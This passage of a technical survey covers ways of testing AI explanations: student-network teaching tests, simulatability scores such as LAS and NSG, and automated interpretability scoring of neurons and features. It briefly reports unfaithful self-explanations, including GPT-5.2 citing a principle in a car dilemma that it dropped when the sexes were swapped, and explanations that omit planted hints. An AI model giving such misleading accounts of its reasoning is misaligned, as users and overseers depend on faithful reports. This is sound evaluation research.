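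The LIME group scored 68%, the attention group 69% and the random group 75%. No difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.35 for random against LIME, 0.14 for random against attention and 0.87 for LIME against attention). With ten people in each group and large differences between individuals, the study could have detected only a large effect. Every group scored above 50%, possibly because the model tended to misjudge reviews that people also find misleading.

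The study therefore provides no evidence that the explanations that helped networks also help people. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that people cannot learn to simulate a model from a few fixed examples, and suggest letting them test their guesses on inputs they choose.

### Explanations optimised for teaching

If a student's progress measures the quality of an explanation, researchers can also use that progress to improve the explanation. Pruthi and colleagues proposed this as future work, and *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022), which Pruthi co-authored, carried it out. Its explainer combines the teacher's *attention heads*, parallel units that each assign their own weights to the input. One adjustable number per head sets how much that head contributes to the explanation, and the teacher itself does not change.

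Let θ stand for the student's parameters and φ for the explainer's. The method solves two problems, one inside the other:

θ\*(φ) = the θ that minimises (mismatch with the teacher's outputs) + β (mismatch with the explanations from φ)

φ\* = the φ that minimises the mismatch between student θ\*(φ) and the teacher on other inputs, without explanations

Solving the inner problem fully for every φ would take too long, so the method alternates small steps. The student first takes a training step using the current explanations. The method then calculates how a small change in φ would have affected the student's training, and adjusts φ in the direction that would have made the student a better imitator.

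On film reviews, the learned explanations helped a great deal. The table gives the percentage of reviews on which student and teacher agreed.

| Explanation | 500 training reviews | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.0 | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| Average of all attention heads | 83.0 | 85.7 | 90.1 |
| Learned combination of heads | 91.5 | 92.6 | 92.8 |

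The gains were smaller on a task with 100 kinds of image, where the learned explanations raised agreement from 81.2% to 83.1% with 2,250 training images and from 85.2% to 86.0% with 9,000. In a third task, the teacher rated the quality of translations, and the student's ratings correlated with the teacher's at 0.75 without explanations, 0.82 with learned explanations and 0.67 with explanations from integrated gradients.

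The learned explanations also looked more like human ones. They scored 0.73 for picking out the words that people had marked in film reviews, compared with 0.68 for the average of all heads, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three volunteers who compared explanations of images also ranked the learned ones first. These results suggest that the explanations are plausible to people, but they don't show that the explanations are faithful to the model.

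Optimising an explanation for teaching makes its teaching score weaker evidence that it describes the teacher. If the search can find a helpful explanation whether or not it is faithful, a high score will be about as likely for an unfaithful explanation as for a faithful one (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Fernandes and colleagues limit this risk by letting the explainer only reweight the teacher's own attention heads (48 in the film-review model). But the heads most useful for teaching may not be the ones the teacher relies on most. A more direct test would be to disable those heads in the teacher and compare the effect with that of disabling other heads.

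The final score should also come from examples and students that were not used in the optimisation. The published equations use the same symbol for the examples that guide the explainer and those that measure the result, although the film-review data included a separate development set that could have guided the explainer. Fernandes and colleagues urge caution about judging explanations by this criterion alone. They note that earlier explainers, optimised with the explanation available at test time, sometimes learned to leak the answer by selecting only punctuation or very common words.

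Teaching value and faithfulness separate completely in Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*. They train a language model to write explanations of mathematics and coding problems, and they give it each problem's solution in advance. Its reward is

(how probable the student finds the solution after reading the explanation) − λ (how much less natural the explanation's steps seem to the student than to the teacher)

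The first part is based on the logarithms of the student's probabilities, and on its own it could reward an explanation that just repeats the solution. The second part, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises steps to which the student would assign low probability given the question and the preceding steps.

Explanations from a teacher with 7 billion parameters trained a student better than reasoning traces from much larger models did. A student of the same size as the teacher averaged 47.4% on three sets of mathematics and science questions after training on 1,000 explanations, compared with 42.4% after training on 1,000 traces. With 17,000 examples, the averages were 49.5% and 46.6%. Some of this smaller difference may be due to chance, since one set has only 30 problems and the students' scores on it differed by one problem.

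This student learns to solve problems rather than imitate its teacher. But the result shows that an explanation can teach well without recording how any model reached an answer, because the teacher started with the solution and worked out a path to it.

### The same explanation can help or harm

A poor score may be due to how the student used the explanation. Pruthi and colleagues ranked integrated gradients second, and it raised their BERT student's accuracy by 1.1 points with 1,000 film reviews. With the same number of reviews from the same collection, Fernandes and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. The two studies used different networks, but Pruthi and colleagues also kept only the top 10% of words and weighted them equally, while Fernandes and colleagues used the scores for all the words. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that this choice may explain the difference.

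The clearest example comes from machine translation. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) compared eight attribution methods by inserting each method's scores into a student's attention. They measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap in wording with a reference translation. On French to English, multiplying the student's attention by the teacher's in the part of the network that reads the French sentence raised BLEU by 28.8 points. Doing the same in the part that links the English words to the French ones lowered BLEU by 7.2 points.

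They also trained another network to reproduce each method's scores. The more accurately this network recovered the three source words that a method scored highest for each translated word, the more that method helped the student, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.97 across the eight methods. A method may therefore score well because this kind of network can easily imitate its output.

However, these students received the attribution scores at test time, and the researchers had computed the scores from the translation the student was supposed to produce. Random scores reduced BLEU by two to three points, so the content of the scores mattered, but that content could include clues to the translation. The experiment lacks the protection against leakage that Pruthi and colleagues built into their test.

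Pruthi and colleagues anticipated the objection that attention ranks first because the student is trained to copy it. They reply that attention also did well under multitask learning with the BiLSTM, which has no attention to align. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't establish that attention ranks first. For that student, integrated gradients and layer conductance both scored higher than attention with 4,000 reviews, and attention led by 0.9 points with 8,000.

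They accept that different explanations might work best with a different student, and recommend averaging over varied students, training procedures and amounts of data, and checking the result with the intended users where possible. Averaging reduces the influence of any one student, but it can't remove a bias that all the students share, such as one towards explanations that are easy for networks to copy.

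### What happens with more data

In another experiment, students learned to imitate a model that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The best way of using the model's explanations raised their scores by 7.9 points with 250 training examples and by 2.9 points with 4,000. With 16,000 examples, the explanations no longer helped.

Pruthi and colleagues find this unsurprising, since a student with enough examples can learn from them what the explanations would have taught it. The score therefore measures how much an explanation reduces the need for examples. An accurate explanation could score zero if the student had plenty of data, so a zero is weak evidence against it. Scores are comparable only when the students had the same amount of data, and testing several amounts is fairer than testing one.

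### Hints about the task

Explanations can also raise a student's agreement with the model just by making the student better at the task. Suppose someone highlights debt and income on every loan application because a textbook on lending recommends comparing them. These highlights could help a student agree with the bank's model even if the model relies on other fields.

The film-review results allow a rough estimate of how much students learned about the teacher itself. The teacher was right 93.5% of the time, so a student that knew every correct answer but nothing about the teacher would agree with the teacher on 93.5% of reviews. The best student in the table agreed on 96.6%. If the teacher was equally accurate on the student's test reviews, this student must have reproduced the teacher's errors on at least 3.1% of reviews, nearly half of the 6.5% the teacher got wrong. By the same calculation,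 the matching student without explanations, which agreed on 94.9%, must have reproduced at least a fifth of the teacher's errors. These are only minimums, so they don't establish how much the explanations contributed. Reporting agreement separately for the reviews the teacher got wrong would measure this more directly.

Hong and Roth found similarly mixed results in newer language models. They trained a small student on larger models' answers to questions about a passage, with or without the larger models' explanations, and withheld the explanations at test time. Lists of important words or sentences produced almost no gain. Step-by-step reasoning raised exact agreement by 15.3 points with a Llama teacher and by 3.3 points with a Mistral teacher.

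Much of this help may come from information about the questions rather than about the teacher. In the simulatability test, where the explanation stays in view, Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points. It also improved predictions of two other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, about three quarters as much, although those models had not written the reasoning.

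The same comparison would strengthen the student-training test. One student would learn from the teacher's outputs and explanations, and another from the same outputs with explanations from a different model of similar accuracy. If both improved equally, the explanations would be useful hints about the task, but there would be no evidence that they contained anything specific to the teacher.

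## Simulatability: predicting a model's behaviour from its explanation

A student network is trained on up to thousands of examples, then tested without explanations. In most simulatability tests, the simulator gets no such training and can see the explanation while it makes its predictions.

The idea of judging a model by whether an observer can predict its outputs goes back to papers by Zachary Lipton in 2016 and by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim in 2017. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal distinguished two versions of the task. In forward simulation, the simulator sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output for that input. In counterfactual simulation, it predicts the output for a changed version of that input.

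Hase and Bansal's simulators were people who studied only 16 or 32 examples. *Evaluating Explanations* points out that many of the differences between explanation methods in this study were not statistically significant. Most later studies have used language models as simulators because they can make thousands of predictions cheaply.

### Measuring the gain

The basic measure is the same subtraction as for student networks: the simulator's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it.

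Suppose the bank's model refuses anyone whose debt is more than half their income. It has refused Ana, who earns 20,000 and owes 15,000, and the explanation given is that her debt was high relative to her income. A simulator who knows only that the model refused her might expect any improvement in her application to reverse the decision. The table shows this simulator's predictions for five changes to her application, before and after reading the explanation.

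| Change to Ana's application | Model's verdict | Prediction without explanation | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income rises to 40,000 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Debt falls to 9,000 | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| Income rises to 40,000 and debt to 30,000 | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |
| New postcode | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ten more years in the same job | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |

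The simulator gets three of five predictions right without the explanation and four with it, a gain of 20 percentage points. The explanation corrected two predictions but made one correct prediction wrong, because it didn't specify how much debt was too much. The gain also depends on which changes the examiner chooses. If all five had been changes of postcode, the simulator would have been right every time without the explanation, and the gain would have been zero.

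### Adjusting for label leakage

Label leakage is a particular problem in forward simulation because the explanation is about the output that the simulator has to predict. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, still show the simulator the explanations but try to correct for the leakage.

Their simulator is T5, a language model that they train to predict another model's outputs. They sometimes hide the input or the explanation during training, so that T5 learns to make predictions from either one alone. If it can get the output right from the explanation alone, they count the explanation as leaking. They then work out the average gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations:

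LAS = ½ (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for non-leaking explanations)

They don't regard leakage as a fault in itself, since good explanations often leak. They estimate that about 85% of the explanations people wrote for a set of common-sense questions leaked, as did about 97% of those written for a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Adjusting for leakage can reverse a ranking. On the common-sense questions, T5 predicted 90.1% of outputs correctly with people's explanations and 92.3% with explanations from one of the language models. After the adjustment, people's explanations scored 14.7 points and the model's scored −1.3, which is indistinguishable from zero. Hase and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate explanations, and the ratings had no clear relationship with the adjusted score. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the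 explanation leaked the answer. People's ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation contains anything beyond the answer.

The score becomes unreliable when nearly all explanations leak, because the leaking and non-leaking groups each count for half regardless of size. Suppose 970 of 1,000 explanations leak. One more correct prediction among the other 30 raises the score by 1.7 points, while one more among the 970 raises it by only 0.05. In one of Hase and colleagues' tests, T5 correctly predicted 99.9% of outputs when given a model's explanations, and the adjusted score was 2.7 with a margin of error of 8.6. If every explanation leaks, the score is undefined because the non-leaking group is empty.

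The formula can also reward empty explanations. Suppose a simulator predicts the model's output correctly 70% of the time from the input alone, and a method's explanations restate that output 99% of the time and are irrelevant otherwise. The restatements raise accuracy in the leaking group from 70% to 100%, a gain of 30 points. If the irrelevant text makes no difference, the other group gains nothing and the average is 15, about the same as the score for people's explanations on the common-sense questions. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) similarly objects that frequent leakage may override the averaging.

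The results also depend on the simulator. Three of the researchers acted as simulators for 600 examples, and the explanations leaked the answer to them in 87 of the 214 cases that T5 had classed as non-leaking. On the sentence task, replacing T5 with another language model lowered the score for people's explanations from 4.3 to −1.1. People's explanations had scored well above one model's with T5 and now scored slightly below them, although the new difference was well within the margin of error.

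Counterfactual simulation avoids the most direct kind of leakage. The simulator already has the model's original output, so an explanation that only restates it adds no information.

### Do language models explain themselves?

Language models can write explanations of their own answers, and researchers have used counterfactual simulation to test them. An early example is *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which measured simulators' accuracy with the explanations but did not subtract their accuracy without them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, subtract this baseline and then divide by the largest gain that was possible. They call the result *Normalized Simulatability Gain*:

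NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For Ana's five cases, the NSG is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, so the explanation halved the simulator's errors. A score of 1 means every prediction was right with the explanation, and a negative score means the simulator made more errors with the explanation than without it.

Mayne and colleagues also wanted the changed questions to stay close to the originals. In an example they take from the 2023 paper, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and the simulator has to predict the model's answer when asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. That answer depends on what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention. To avoid such cases, they used seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and income, and turned each record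 into a yes-or-no question. Each changed question came from another record in the same dataset that differed in at most two features.

They tested 18 language models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions, with five language models as simulators. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Model explaining itself | Simulators' accuracy without explanation | With explanation | NSG |
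|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 |

On average, each of the 18 models' explanations helped simulators predict its behaviour. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored highest, and scores showed no clear trend with size among the commercial models. Scores varied more between subjects than between models, from 42.8% on diabetes to 6.0% on dilemmas about whom a car should hit when it cannot avoid everyone. On those dilemmas Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, which means simulators predicted its choices better without its explanations.

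The dilemmas also give an example of a misleading explanation. When staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women, GPT-5.2 stayed on course and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. In about 6 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five simulators made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation.

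Some of the remaining errors arise because Qwen 3 32B sometimes gives different answers to the same question, not because of the explanations. Even a simulator that always predicted the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of only 77.8%. The actual score was 35.6%, so this randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

Part of the gain came from correcting the simulators' tendency to expect the model to change its answer when it didn't. In cases where the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17 to 39% of the time without explanations and 12 to 20% of the time with them. Any sensible explanation might have produced some of that improvement, whether or not it described the model's own reasons.

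### Is a model's own explanation better than another model's?

Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. They used only the top three models from each family, and simulators from outside both families. The last column of the table is the score with the other models' explanations divided by the score with the models' own.

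| Model family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and each of these differences is unlikely to be due to chance. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. The Gemma models don't write out their reasoning before answering, so their advantage can't come from access to a hidden draft.

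However, around nine tenths of the gain remained when another model wrote the explanation. Most of the benefit could come from general hints about the question, such as which symptoms usually matter in heart disease. The two models may also have given the same answer for similar reasons, in which case the other model's explanation would be largely true of both. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, so only the remaining tenth or so of the gain is good evidence that a model was describing something specific to itself.

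### Explanations that help weak simulators and hurt strong ones

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) reached a less encouraging result. An AI agent searched a model's replies to real prompts for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompt in various ways to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining code that contained a function with parameters called "max" and "min". It misstated the range of numbers the function could return in 26 of 30 replies. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" reduced this to one reply in 30.

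In the simulatability test, the simulator reads a conversation and predicts whether a particular edit would greatly change how often a behaviour occurs. When two Qwen models explained their own behaviour, simulators that also read the explanations predicted no better than those that read the conversation alone.

Karvonen and colleagues then trained both models on tens of thousands of explanations from the agent's investigations. The trained models' explanations made the weakest of five simulators more accurate but the strongest ones less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the drop to confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A strong simulator could already predict well from the conversation, so wrong claims could reduce its accuracy more. An examiner who used only the weakest simulator would have concluded that the training had improved the explanations.

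In another test, the researchers planted hints in questions and checked whether a model's explanation mentioned the hint when the hint had changed the model's answer and left it out otherwise. Training raised the larger Qwen model's accuracy from 59% to 68%, but the smaller one did not improve.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their findings may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks differ. A medical record has a short list of features, and an explanation can name the ones that mattered. A long conversation contains many possible causes of a behaviour, and the agent had selected these behaviours because they were unexpected, so a model's conventional account of itself was more likely to be wrong.

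The two studies also report different results on self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on identical data about the Qwen model's behaviour, then asked both to predict the effects of new edits on it. The Llama model did as well as the Qwen model, and swapping the roles gave the same result. This suggests that the small advantage Mayne and colleagues found is fragile, but doesn't contradict it, because the tests measure different abilities.

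The same edits can be used to test interpretability tools. Before Claude Opus 4.8 made its predictions, Karvonen and colleagues let it consult three tools that read a model's activations: a set of sparse autoencoders, a tool that describes activations in words, and a tool that answers questions about them. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone, and the result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt under test and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. For the tool that writes descriptions, a language model judge found an explicit statement of cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

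This result seriously challenges the tools' usefulness for explaining everyday behaviour, though it doesn't show that their outputs were false. An accurate description of an activation doesn't help the simulator if it can already infer the same thing from the conversation. The same kinds of tools have helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide something.

### People as simulators

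In a January 2026 study, people gained much less from explanations than language models did. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked language models yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and then altered the questions in seven ways, for example by changing "all" to "some" or adding a relevant fact. Two language models of different strength predicted the answers to the altered questions, with and without explanations.

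| Simulator | Average gain with step-by-step reasoning | Average gain with an explanation written after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker language model | 30.2 points | 31.5 points |
| Stronger language model | 14.9 points | 15.6 points |

The weaker model gained about twice as much, largely because it started from a lower score. On questions with an added fact, its accuracy without an explanation was 40.5%, below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions. This is probably because simulators could decline to make a prediction, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often.

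Twenty-eight people did the same task for GPT-4's answers. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. With 100 predictions for each of the seven kinds of question, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 2.6 points if the predictions are independent, so the improvement could be due to chance. Accuracy also stayed the same for one kind of question and fell slightly for another, so the abstract's claim that explanations "consistently improve" people's accuracy is too strong. The rise in confidence is much clearer, and it is worrying because their accuracy barely improved.

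The participants' comments show how an explanation can mislead. One person read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a persuasive explanation that didn't determine the model's next answer.

The language models were also poor substitutes for people. On the questions people had answered, a language model made the same prediction as they did only about 60% of the time. Two simulators guessing yes or no at random would agree about half the time. Gains in this kind of test also don't reliably predict gains in others. For the lists of important words that barely helped student networks in later work by Hong and Roth, a simulator's gain correlated only weakly, or even negatively, with a student's.

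### When the simulator solves the task itself

A language model that already knows how to do the task may not need the explanation, or may ignore it. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues investigated this problem in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026). They replicated and extended ConSim, a test for concept-based explanations that Poché and other colleagues published in 2025.

In ConSim, a language model (the simulator) tries to predict a text classifier's labels. The classifier might sort short biographies by profession, or film reviews into positive and negative. In the fullest version, the simulator first sees the names of the categories, 20 texts with the classifier's labels, and explanations of which concepts count towards each category. It then predicts the classifier's labels for 20 new texts, which come without explanations. ConSim selects the texts so that the classifier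 mislabels about half of them, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score only about 0.5.

The replication used six collections of texts and repeated each test with 50 random selections. It broadly reproduced the original ranking of methods for finding concepts, with sparse autoencoders first and two older techniques, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, near the bottom. But when the simulators could see the category names, the scores with and without explanations overlapped heavily.

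Poché and colleagues then gave the simulators only a description of the task and the category names. The simulators had no examples of the classifier's behaviour and no explanations, yet they scored above 0.7 on several of the collections. Even if they matched the classifier on every text it had labelled correctly, they must also have matched at least 40% of its errors:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

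They had no information about this classifier, so they probably made mistakes on the same texts. For example, a surgeon's biography may read like a general physician's, and both models may label it "physician".

Adding explanations changed few predictions. With Qwen 3.5 9B as the simulator, concept explanations and lists of important words both produced statistically significant gains, but these were small compared with the variation between tests. Two other simulators showed a similar pattern, while a fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, showed the reverse. On a set of film reviews, the simulators almost always gave the correct label whatever information they had, including for reviews the classifier had mislabelled.

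The quality of the explanation sometimes made no difference to the score. When the categories were dentist, physician and surgeon, a sparse autoencoder found a concept that supported "dentist", described as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified". Singular value decomposition found one about scholarship and professors that counted against "dentist". Both methods scored 0.712. Telling the simulator to reproduce another classifier's labels, even when it disagreed with them, generally lowered the scores.

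Poché and colleagues propose that simulators mostly solve the task themselves and use the explanation only to adjust their answers slightly. The clearest gains fit this account, because they came from categories that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. But the results would also fit if the explanations contained little new information, and the researchers don't claim to have shown that simulators ignore explanations. The simulators all had fewer than 15 billion parameters and none reasoned before answering, so stronger models might make better use of an explanation.

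### Hiding the category names

To prevent this shortcut, ConSim can replace the category names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1", so that the simulator has to learn what each label means from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates a new problem. They added a trivial method that uses the category names as concepts, so its explanation for a text that the classifier had labelled "Class_0" might be "surgeon".

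This method beat every other concept method once the labels were anonymous. Its explanations contain no information about how the classifier recognises surgeons, but they reveal which label means "surgeon", so the simulator can sort the biographies using its own knowledge. Removing the category names from the explanations would not fully solve the problem, because a concept described as "operating theatre, scalpel, incision" would identify the category just as well.

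A real explanation may score well under anonymous labels for the same reason. In the bank's case, the simulator might have to predict "A" or "B" without knowing which means refusal. An explanation that links "A" with bankruptcy and missed payments would help it a great deal by suggesting that "A" means refusal, even if the model used neither in its decisions.

Poché and colleagues make five recommendations for future tests:

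- Include a large share of the model's errors, since these show what is particular to the model.
- Include a baseline that leaks the labels, such as their trivial method, and check that real explanations beat it.
- Use several simulators, report their results separately, and favour the more capable ones.
- Repeat the test enough times for stable estimates, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance.
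- Choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't solve from what it already knows.

The advice to favour capable simulators has a drawback, because they can gain less from explanations. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, the simulator with the lowest accuracy without explanations gained 11.9 points from them, and the one with the highest gained 4.8. Dividing each gain by the largest gain possible gives about 34% and 23%, which narrows the difference but doesn't remove it. A small gain from a strong simulator may only mean that it could already predict most of the model's behaviour without explanations, which is one reason to choose hard tasks as well. Deciding how strong the learner should be is a problem for every kind of teaching test.

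### Predicting the output without knowing the mechanism

Even a perfect score would not show what mechanism produced the outputs. The test used by Mayne and colleagues measures only whether simulators can predict outputs, though they describe an NSG of 1 as perfectly faithful. Suppose the bank replaced its model with a table that listed the model's verdict for every possible pair of income and debt. The explanation "her debt was more than half her income" would still predict every verdict, although the table never compares the two numbers. The explanation would get the same simulatability score for the model and the table, even though its faithfulness to them would differ.

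Changing the input does test one kind of causal claim. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' examples, a model had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 replies, and in its written reasoning it attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the show was moved to the end of the list, the model chose it in only four of 30 replies, so the show's position was a major cause of the choice.

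But the experiment doesn't show how, inside the network, the position affected the choice, and several mechanisms could produce the same preference. Karvonen and colleagues therefore define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that such experiments can test, and exclude claims about the model's internal computation. Hong and Roth likewise don't claim that helpful explanations are faithful.

Most interpretability findings make claims about a model's internals. If a simulator can predict the loan model's refusals, that supports the claim that the ratio of debt to income affects the verdict, but it is almost no evidence that a particular direction encodes that ratio. One way to test the finding more directly is to ask the simulator to predict the activity of the neuron or feature itself.

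## Predicting a neuron or feature from its description

A simulator can also predict the activity of a single neuron or feature from its description. Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A neuron has a separate activation for each token, so even a short passage gives the examiner many predictions to check. Researchers call the procedure *automated interpretability* because language models both write the descriptions and make the predictions.

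### How the score works

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the procedure for language models in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. It works as follows:

1. The researchers run a large collection of text through the model and collect passages that strongly activate the neuron.
2. One language model, the explainer, sees these passages with their activations and writes a short description.
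3. Another, the simulator, sees only the description and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of some test passages.
4. The researchers compare the predictions with the real activations.

The score is the correlation between the two. With *a* for the actual activations, *p* for the predicted ones, and *ā* and *p̄* for their averages, it is

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) / √( Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*p* − *p̄*)² )

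A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. Doubling every prediction leaves the score unchanged, so the simulator only has to get the pattern right.

Suppose an explainer has proposed two descriptions of a neuron, and the test passage is "I owe the bank money" (all numbers are invented).

| Token | Actual activation | Prediction from "words about owing" | Prediction from "words about money" |
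|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| owe | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bank | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| money | 2 | 0 | 10 |

The first description scores 0.97 and the second 0.14, although both would sound reasonable to someone who had seen only a few passages about debt.

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2 and to score the descriptions. Just over 1,000 descriptions, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly. Scores improved when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them. A low score is hard to interpret because, as OpenAI notes, a neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts or to one that people have no word for.

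### Cheaper tests, and tests without a description

Predicting a number for every token is expensive, so later researchers turned to yes-or-no questions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two popular versions. In *detection*, a judge reads the description and a passage, then decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the judge decides whether they fit the description. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that its pipeline could interpret 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for $1,300 to $8,500, depending on the language model used, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

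Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, leave out the description. Their judge sees five passages, four that activate a feature and one that does not, and has to find the odd one out. This is close to a very short lesson from prototypes, since the judge must work out the pattern from the examples. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 sparse autoencoder features and were right 65% of the time, against 20% for guessing. A language model's scores for the same features correlated with theirs at 0.85.

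The test does not penalise a feature for the explainer's poor choice of words. But a judge can succeed whenever the other four passages have something in common, and in the BERT experiment even the top sentences for random directions usually did.

### High scores that don't depend on the description

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows that a simple rule can outscore language model judges. Neuronpedia, a website that stores descriptions of features and their scores, runs fuzzing on passages of 17 tokens. It centres the active passages on the token with the highest activation, so the middle token is nearly always marked in these passages and rarely in the others. For 500 features of GPT-2, answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked gave an accuracy of 0.979, averaged over active and inactive passages, while the language model judges reached 0.838.

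Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code. Under a more cautious assumption about the inactive passages, the middle-token rule's accuracy fell to 0.880 and its lead over the judges was no longer clear. Another rule, which only counts the marks, avoids most of this uncertainty and reached 0.969. The judges may have reached their scores without using these clues, since they rarely made the same mistake in the few cases where the middle-token rule was wrong. But a high score on these passages still doesn't prove that the description helped.

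The original correlation score has a similar problem, because the examiner pools tokens from active and inactive passages. Suppose the test also includes "Cows eat grass all day", on which the neuron is inactive, as both descriptions predict. The score for "words about money" rises from 0.14 to 0.36, though its predictions for the first passage are no better. A rule that predicts equal activity on every token of the first passage and none on the second scores 0.42 without using any description.

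This happens with real data too. OpenAI's files list each neuron's most active passages first. Across 400 neurons, Chen found that predicting activity on the first five passages scored 0.227, while GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, so the comparison somewhat overstates how well it works, but a score of 0.2 still means little on this test.

A better control is to give the simulator a description that belongs to a different feature. Chen did this with ordinary passages cut at random positions, which removes the clue from the middle token. A commercial model called Jev scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, averaged over 49 features. A smaller open model scored 0.194 and 0.019, respectively. On these passages, the simulators' success depended on the descriptions' content.

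Even a fair score may not be repeatable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features in each experiment several times, changing one part of the procedure at a time. The table shows roughly what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 would mean each feature always got the same score, and values near or below 0 mean a feature's score in one run barely predicts its score in the next. The first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B, a larger language model.

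| What changed between runs | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages drawn from the same collection | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| The collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| The explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| The wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

A feature's score may reasonably differ between collections of text, since the feature may have a clear meaning in computer code and none in an encyclopedia. That doesn't explain differences between draws of passages from the same collection. With simulation or detection, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as chance would predict. Average scores varied much less, so the method is better suited to comparing large sets of features than to supporting a claim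 about one feature. A researcher testing only one should score it on many separate draws.

### Random networks as a control

The strongest negative control repeats the whole procedure after removing what the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random parameters. (Transformers are the standard design for language models.) They also included a version of the trained model in which every token started from fresh random noise, so the same word produced a different vector each time it appeared.

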